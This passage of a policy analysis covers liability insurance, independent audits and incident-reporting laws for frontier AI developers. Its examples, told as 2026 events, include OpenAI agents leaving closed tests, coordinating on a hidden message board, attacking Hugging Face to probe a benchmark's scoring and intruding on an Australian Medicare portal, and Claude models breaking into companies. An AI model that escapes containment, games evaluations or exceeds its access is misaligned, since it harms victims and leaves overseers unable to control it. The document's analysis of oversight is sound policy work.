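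Compulsory insurance would prevent that. Weil wants to require it of frontier developers from the moment they use a model internally, and perhaps earlier. Britain's law on self-driving cars is a useful model for paying victims. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to find out which software failed. A similar rule for agents would let Hugging Face's engineers rebuild their servers while OpenAI's insurer argued with the maker of the flawed software.

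Compulsory insurance gives insurers a lot of power, because a developer that no insurer will cover has to stop work. This could be a better check than a slow regulator, or it could let a few cautious underwriters decide who may do AI research. Insurers would also want outside evidence before setting a price, which is one reason for the independent audits covered in the next section.

Some people look to nuclear power as a model for compensating the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant buys private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. A shared pool would give each AI developer a reason to object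 when a rival runs careless tests. But the nuclear pool spreads a loss over more than 90 reactors, and a pool of five or six developers would be much weaker.

The cap is also a subsidy. In the example above, a developer with $200 million in assets left out a worthwhile safeguard because it could not lose more than that. A legal cap of $200 million would give even the richest developer the same incentive to leave it out. Congress could justify a cap if it wanted something built that developers would otherwise refuse to build, as it did with nuclear power, but frontier developers have shown no such reluctance. If they get a cap, they should have to accept close inspection in return.

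### What cyber insurance has achieved

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than 20 years, so there is some evidence on whether insurance improves security. Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan (2021) studied the question for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*. They found that insurance had done little so far to improve companies' security. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and an insurer that asked for too many precautions could lose clients to less demanding rivals.

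Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. Insurers then raised premiums sharply, and many refused clients who did not use basic protections such as a second login step and offline backups. This probably made some companies safer, but insurers acted only after the losses, and they asked for precautions that security experts had recommended for years.

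Evidence on whether insurers' security demands work is still weak. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their later claims and found that those with securely configured systems had far fewer incidents. Companies that configure their systems well are probably careful in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that insurers' demands reduced incidents.

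AI insurers may do better in one respect, because a frontier developer is a large enough client to justify sending in an expert team. A questionnaire would have been nearly useless in 2026, when Anthropic would have answered in good faith, but wrongly, that its test machines had no internet access. Insurers would still have much less data to learn from than they had with ransomware, and relying on them would be unwise because the first large loss could be the worst.

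### When nobody owns the agent

Both liability and insurance need someone to hold responsible, as P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026). California could sue OpenAI because the agents belonged to it. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill from a cryptocurrency wallet that only Lucy controls. No one has documented such an agent, although Lopez thinks current technology would allow it.

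A more ordinary version of the problem already exists. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it as an agent through stolen accounts and leave the victim with no idea whom to sue. One response is to make agents easier to trace. The Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation launched in November 2026, is meant to identify the people behind agents, much as domain names and security certificates identify the people behind websites. It would help with agents whose owners register them, but criminals are unlikely to do so.

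Motor insurance has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In Britain, victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau. All motor insurers fund the Bureau and recover the cost through insured drivers' premiums. A levy on AI developers and hosting companies could pay for a similar fund. The fund would not deter Lucy, just as the Bureau does not deter hit-and-run drivers, but the company whose servers she broke into could claim the cost of repairs from it.

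## Independent audits of AI developers

Insurers pricing coverage for a frontier AI developer, and officials judging whether one is a concern, mostly have to rely on what the developer says about itself. In an independent audit, an outside body examines the developer against a stated standard and reports whether its claims are accurate and its safeguards work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts independent audits with the approach of earlier laws in California, New York and the European Union, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks.

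People often use the word "audit" for two other kinds of work. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and an investigation reconstructs an incident afterwards. When the Claude models broke into real companies, Irregular was evaluating the models' hacking ability, and it may have measured that ability well. An auditor would have asked whether the test machines were really cut off from the internet. Anthropic later investigated itself by searching its test records.

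An auditor has to settle the scope, adopt a standard, get access, run tests and give an opinion, and then somebody has to act on that opinion. Every step is harder when the subject is a model that changes every few weeks and may never be released outside the company.

### Scope and standard

Financial auditors examine one company over one year. A frontier developer may have dozens of versions of a model at once, and the most dangerous may be unknown outside the company. An audit of OpenAI's released models in June 2026 would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

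An audit of paperwork can miss just as much. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not place a general duty on such firms to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves.

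The usual standard for AI audits is the developer's own safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits the risk of catastrophe. Illinois uses this standard, and so does one of the two audits in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The framework gives the auditor something definite to check, but it also lets the developer choose the terms on which it is judged. A company that promises to respond to alerts within a reasonable time will pass more easily than one that promises to respond within 30 minutes. The federal bill limits this discretion by having a new under secretary of commerce for AI security set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

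The bill adds a second audit for the very largest developers, in which the auditor judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This lets the auditor criticise a weak framework even if the developer has followed it perfectly. But the auditor would have to estimate how much good a model will do and weigh that against the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

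### Access and tests

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between questioning a model, examining its internal workings, and seeing how the developer built and tested it. The last of these would have been the most useful in 2026, because nobody could have learned by questioning OpenAI's models that one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages in May.

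Developers have good reason to limit auditors' access, because a leaked copy of a frontier model could do more harm than the audit prevents. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer keep documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying during the ordinary yearly audit. These limits are sensible for the model itself but risky for test records, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The rules for the largest developers are better because they would require restrictions to be narrowly tailored and the auditor to describe any serious limits in its report.

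Auditors usually test a sample, which works badly for rare failures. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. The auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Testing the network connection would have taken far less work, but someone would have had to think of it.

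Models may also detect signs that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Records of their ordinary work are therefore better evidence than a demonstration staged for the audit.

### Opinion and consequence

Financial auditors give an opinion on a year that is already over, but readers of an AI audit want to know whether the company is safe now, and the opinion goes out of date quickly. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly audits. Under the federal bill, auditors of the largest developers would report at least every six months, but task length would still nearly triple between reports. The auditors would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

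The bill is weaker on making developers follow an auditor's recommendations. A developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor in writing how it will respond, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but the bill's list of punishable violations does not include rejecting the recommendations. If the developer replied that it would do nothing, the auditor could record its disapproval, but would have to refer the case to the secretary of commerce only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then consider an emergency order. The bill would let the under secretary close part of this gap by issuing rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

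### What METR could establish after the July attack

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can do with unusual access. The brief investigation was published on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI released its own account. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding is useful for designing future tests, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

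Reading the messages and files at one minute each would take a person about 29 working weeks, so METR used AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, puts the cost at about $400,000 in access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

This arrangement is awkward, although it doesn't mean METR was wrong. A model might miss the same problems as related models, or interpret their reasoning too charitably. METR could reduce this risk by checking samples by hand or repeating the analysis with another company's model, though a developer may not want a rival's systems to process its internal records. A public fund could at least pay for the computing. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, investigating every case at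 the July price would cost about $32 million. Most of the cases were probably much smaller. The federal bill's tougher audit would also apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

An investigator can learn from the agents' messages and reasoning what the agents did and, with some caution, why, but can learn much less about the company. To find out why managers let the tests resume after 5 July, an investigator would need to interview staff and read internal correspondence. OpenAI could have refused METR any access, because no American law gave outside evaluators a right to it. But California's lawyers can demand documents and testimony as their case proceeds.

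### What legislators have enacted and proposed

The Illinois law, SB 315, is the most demanding that any American state has enacted, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, but it goes further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any covered company, the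 first penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of revenue.

California has instead regulated the auditors. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a status called independent verification organisation for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state to have only its criteria and application procedures ready by January 2028, although news reports said it had to certify the organisations by then. No developer has to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary.

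Early versions of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits. In the final version, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. An audit could still matter in a negligence case, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI developers. A developer could cite a good audit as evidence that it was careful, and a victim could cite a bad one as evidence that it was not. This also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

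The companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the independence rules became looser during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who has just signed a favourable report could therefore apply for a job with the developer, provided that nothing else about the relationship compromised the audit.

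Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need a yearly audit against their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill expressly includes internal use in the organisation's work.

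On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that promised the public an audit and never had one might still face a claim for deceiving consumers, if the promise was specific enough. The accord's main advantage is that companies could start immediately, while the audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028.

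| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Scope and access | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Attorney general may seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | No right of access | Criteria for designating auditors | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
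| California AB 1405 | The auditor's client | No duty to undergo an audit | Register of auditors | No penalty for the client; auditors can lose registration for misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably needed | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million a day for breaching its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Developer, from a licensed list | The same, with unredacted records and internal use included | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Written reply; referral if catastrophe is imminent |
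| White House Accord | Presumably the company | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty | No legal penalty |

### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers over catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the bill does not affect general laws.

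The timing is a problem because the bill gives no separate starting date for preemption, which would presumably apply from the day the president signed. Developers would then have up to a year before the first federal audit. The tougher audits would start later still, a year after the government licensed the first verification organisation able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, these audits would never begin, but states would still be barred from filling the gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft in which preemption lasted three years, but the July text has no end date.

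Preemption would also apply to laws on AI developers of any size, while the federal audits would cover only companies above the spending and revenue thresholds. The under secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them. If cheap models became as dangerous as today's frontier models, neither a state nor the under secretary could order an audit of their developers without a new act of Congress.

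After the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's approach would protect Illinois's audits, but courts would have to decide which law is stricter. Illinois's law has a higher revenue threshold than the federal bill and sets fines per violation, while the federal fines can build up daily.

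Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Almost by definition, this work happens inside the company, so an audit tied to a product's release would come too late. An auditor would need to see what the systems were allowed to change, which of their changes a person had reviewed, and whether someone could undo them.

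### When the audited company no longer picks its auditor

Under all of these schemes, the developer can choose its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that who chooses the auditor matters a great deal. Polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution board. The factories chose the auditors, could replace them, and often paid them less than proper measurements would cost.

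The researchers worked with 473 factories over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited some factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

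Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

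Factories in the reformed group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The auditors could not punish anyone, but they sent their reports to the pollution board, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

In a second experiment with factories in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections. Average emissions hardly changed. The board reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, whom its officials were already good at finding. More inspections therefore do little if they mostly find violations that nobody will punish.

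The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI. A verification organisation might have only three or four possible clients, so losing one would do it serious harm, and it would have a strong reason to please each of them. The American laws and bills forbid some financial ties, and both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act ban fees that depend on the result. But Gujarat's auditors filed false reports without such a bonus, because they knew the factory could hire somebody else next time. SB 813 also allows auditors to charge their clients "reasonable market rates", and those rates may reflect a demand for easy audits.

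The method is harder to transfer to AI audits. Particulate emissions have a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. An AI auditor has no comparable number for judging whether a safety framework is adequate, and the model may have changed before a second auditor arrives. Random assignment also works best with hundreds of companies and many interchangeable auditors. Finally, the experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of the parts together.

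Some parts would still be easy to adopt. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public agency could assign auditors at random from a qualified list. Repeat checks would work for concrete questions, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet or whether an alert wakes someone up. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for such checks, because the under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings. But the developer would still choose the auditor for its regular reports, so random assignment would be the most valuable amendment.

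### Competing auditors and moving standards

Gillian Hadfield wants more competition between private overseers. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to invent cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

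The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations closely resemble this. Each would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. It would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

Regulatory markets work best when governments can observe the outcome. A city could compare private regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' accident rates. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. If a careless regulator's clients had a 2 per cent chance between them of causing one each year, the regulator would still have a more than 80 per cent chance of a clean record after a decade. Its clients would have saved time and money, and more careful regulators would have lost business to it. The government would have to judge regulators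 on their methods, which requires the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because no small organisation could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and few would enter the business unprotected. But this wording is too generous, because a company that lost billions could not sue a verifier that had lied.

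David Manheim and colleagues (2024) are more concerned about who writes the standards. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, they argue that publishing more and more auditing standards does harm, because the standards conflict, people ignore them and they become outdated as the technology changes. They propose a permanent board to keep revising audit methods, as similar bodies do in accounting and aviation. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by creating working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

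American accounting shows that audits can still be poor when a permanent board sets standards and inspects auditors. Congress created such a board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 even though its auditor had approved its accounts. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. They choose many of these audits for their apparent risk, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, 46 per cent is high for a profession with a century of experience and a clear definition of profit, and AI auditors lack both that experience and a comparably clear measure.

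Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 resembles the outside testing that developers already buy, with limited time and access. The auditor sees more confidential information at each higher level. Level 4 is meant to be reliable enough for treaties between rival countries, so the auditor would have to be able to detect active deception by the developer. AVERI suggests Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

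Insurers could use the levels to offer larger discounts for deeper audits. The levels would also make it harder for a company to advertise a week of outside testing as proof of safety. None of the laws and bills in the table uses a scale like this, so two developers could meet the same legal duty with audits of very different depth.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its models and staff. In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

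This would keep audit opinions from going out of date. An annual audit would probably have come at the wrong time to catch the warnings that OpenAI missed before the July attack. An auditor who read the incident channel every day could have asked why agents had a message board, and would have had less reason than the managers to want the tests back on schedule.

Nuclear regulation is a well-tested model for auditing AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that examiners stationed in large banks were often too deferential to them. Some feared the bank would stop giving them information if they were too critical.

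An evaluator at an AI company would have even more reason to be polite if the company could end the arrangement. The commission's inspectors work for the government, and a nuclear plant can't dismiss them. An evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily needs at least a fixed term, a right to speak to the board and an official to contact with concerns. Without permission to report outside the company, an evaluator who noticed the message board would have had to persuade the same managers who missed its significance.

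### Who can do the work, and for whom

Frontier audits need people who understand machine learning, computer security and auditing, and developers can pay them more than auditors can. California's register could make the shortage worse. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which an accounting firm could afford more easily than a group of academics. Accountants would also be exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules.

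The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act would let a verification organisation subcontract parts of its work to specialists while remaining responsible for the result. This should help more than lowering the entry requirements would, because a small team that knows how to test containment could do just that work while someone else examines the company's governance. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many verification organisations there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

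Few start-ups spend $1 billion in three years, so the current thresholds make it unlikely that audits will burden small AI companies and protect large ones, as some people fear. A bigger weakness is that Illinois requires audits only of companies above a minimum revenue, and the federal bill sets minimums for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that used its models only for its own research could spend $20 billion developing them and escape the audits because it sold nothing.

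The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in a September 2026 paper that audits focused on catastrophe miss everyday harm. The legal definitions support the objection. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The Medicare intrusion fell far below these thresholds, and so does a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, however many it rejects. A catastrophe audit would still examine the containment that failed in July, because the same failure could have much worse results next time, but it would not examine the hiring tool.

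The federal bill would leave states free to require other kinds of audit, because its ban covers only audits related to catastrophic risk. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers that found 18 published audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

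## Incident reports and the power to stop a system

An auditor who reports every six months would probably miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. Officials also need incident reports, filed with an authority within a set time after an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. These reports do little good unless someone can act on them, if necessary by ordering the developer to stop the system.

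### How the news reached the Australian government

The Medicare intrusion is the best-documented example of how news of an incident spreads, because the Australian government has tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

OpenAI's agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's records contained evidence of the intrusion from then on, but nobody at the company noticed it until a search of billions of past runs in August. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had only its own logs and saw nothing wrong. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the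 breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not written to the agency.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks sharing partial information early is better. Other companies will be tempted to wait for the same reason, so a reporting law should require very little in the first notice and let companies add to it later.

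The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this mailbox only once a day, and they opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the mailbox attracts hoaxes.

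After a weekend, the agency's testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They could check the flaw, but only OpenAI knew how its agent had used it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence service, needed five days to get a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Until that call on 22 September, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

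The government was also slow to share the news internally. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's new AI Safety Institute heard only nine days after the email. A member of Gallagher's staff had to ask the agency's security chief whether he had contacted the institute, and he had not. TechRadar reports that investigators later looked at three other public bodies the agent might have affected. An earlier warning would have let those bodies search their own logs weeks sooner.

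Nobody considered an order to stop the agent, since its run had ended in June, before the government could have given one. An order could have applied only to later tests.

### Which laws require a report

Four sets of rules come closest to covering incidents like this.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that injures or kills someone; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, police or a public safety agency |
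| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Under the code, when the developer learns that its model was involved | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
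| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), not yet in effect | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | When the victim reasonably believes an incident has occurred, or makes the payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but nobody has to report under it yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early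 2027 as the likely date for it to take effect. About 316,000 organisations would have to report under the draft rule, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

CIRCIA requires the victim to report, which is sensible for ordinary hacking because criminals don't report themselves. But victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and in most of the 2026 cases the victim noticed nothing. The other laws require the developer to report, and the developer has better records. A body that received both kinds of report could also match those about the same incident. In July, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

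The conditions that trigger a report are a bigger problem than the deadlines for filing one. SB 53 was in force throughout the summer, but nobody died or was injured in either the Medicare intrusion or the attack on Hugging Face, so the triggers that require death or injury were not met. California could invoke the deception clause for the July attack on Hugging Face, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but it would have to show that they did so by deceiving the company and that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. There seems to be no such argument in the Medicare case. The RAISE Act would probably not cover either case, for the same reasons.

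The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. That might cover the July attack, but the EU's rules mostly exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. None of the four laws requires the developer to warn the victim. Reporting the Medicare intrusion to officials in Sacramento or Brussels would have helped Australia only if they had passed the report on.

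### The Medicare case against the clock

Even a law that required OpenAI to report the intrusion would have saved less time than the law's deadline suggests. It could have shortened only the 30 days between 11 August, when the company discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI's email.

| Deadline from discovery | Latest date for notice | Days after the intrusion | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 August | 55 | 29 |
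| 72 hours | 14 August | 57 | 27 |
| 5 days | 16 August | 59 | 25 |
| 15 days | 26 August | 69 | 15 |
| No deadline (what happened) | 10 September | 84 | 0 |

Legislators argue over whether to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, a change that would have brought the notice forward by 12 days. If OpenAI had instead found the intrusion within a week and still taken 30 days to report it, Australia would have heard within 37 days. With a weekly review and a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard within ten days.

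A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can make matters worse if developers have no duty to monitor, because they can avoid reporting incidents by not searching their records. Legislators could instead run the deadline from the date when a competent developer would have found the incident, but a court would have to settle that date afterwards. It would be simpler to require developers to keep records of every run in which a model uses tools, and to review them within a fixed time. An auditor could test the review by planting a harmless fake intrusion in the records and timing how long the developer takes to find it.

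Monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. ACS reports that, in the week before the Australian inquiry's hearing on 6 October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 specialised chips. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025, so much of the cost comes from working through a backlog. Checking tests as they run also costs money, but a company that does so may find a problem while it can still stop it.

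The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill whose audits the last section described, has a better reporting trigger than the state laws. A developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened, even if nobody was hurt. If a life was in imminent danger, the developer would have to alert the police within 24 hours.

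Under this wording, OpenAI might have owed the government a report by 8 July, three days before the attack. The managers who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing, but the company may already have had enough facts for a reasonable belief. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could argue that a few messages between agents did not amount to it. The under secretary of commerce, who would receive the reports, should settle this with examples, including agents that reach the internet from a supposedly closed test.

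Some members of Congress want an even wider reporting duty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would also require developers to report dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. Australia is considering compulsory reporting too, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome the requirement.

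### What disclosure laws have achieved before

In 2003, California became the first American state to make companies tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

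That benefit is modest, and the estimate is uncertain because many victims of identity theft never learn how the thief got their details, and a notice may prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored. The laws could help by letting people who get a notice watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and by leading companies to improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices. The estimate does not show how much each contributed.

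Keeping AI incident reports confidential would largely prevent affected companies from acting on them and customers from using them to avoid careless developers. For example, a company whose servers an agent had entered would not see the report that could prompt it to change its passwords. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first such summary would be due by January 2028.

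Confidential reporting can work for near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes and close calls, and its analysts use them to warn airlines and regulators about hazards. Pilots report partly because NASA cannot punish them and the aviation regulator often waives penalties for those who report. But there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a summary of AI incidents will either reveal who was involved or be too vague to help.

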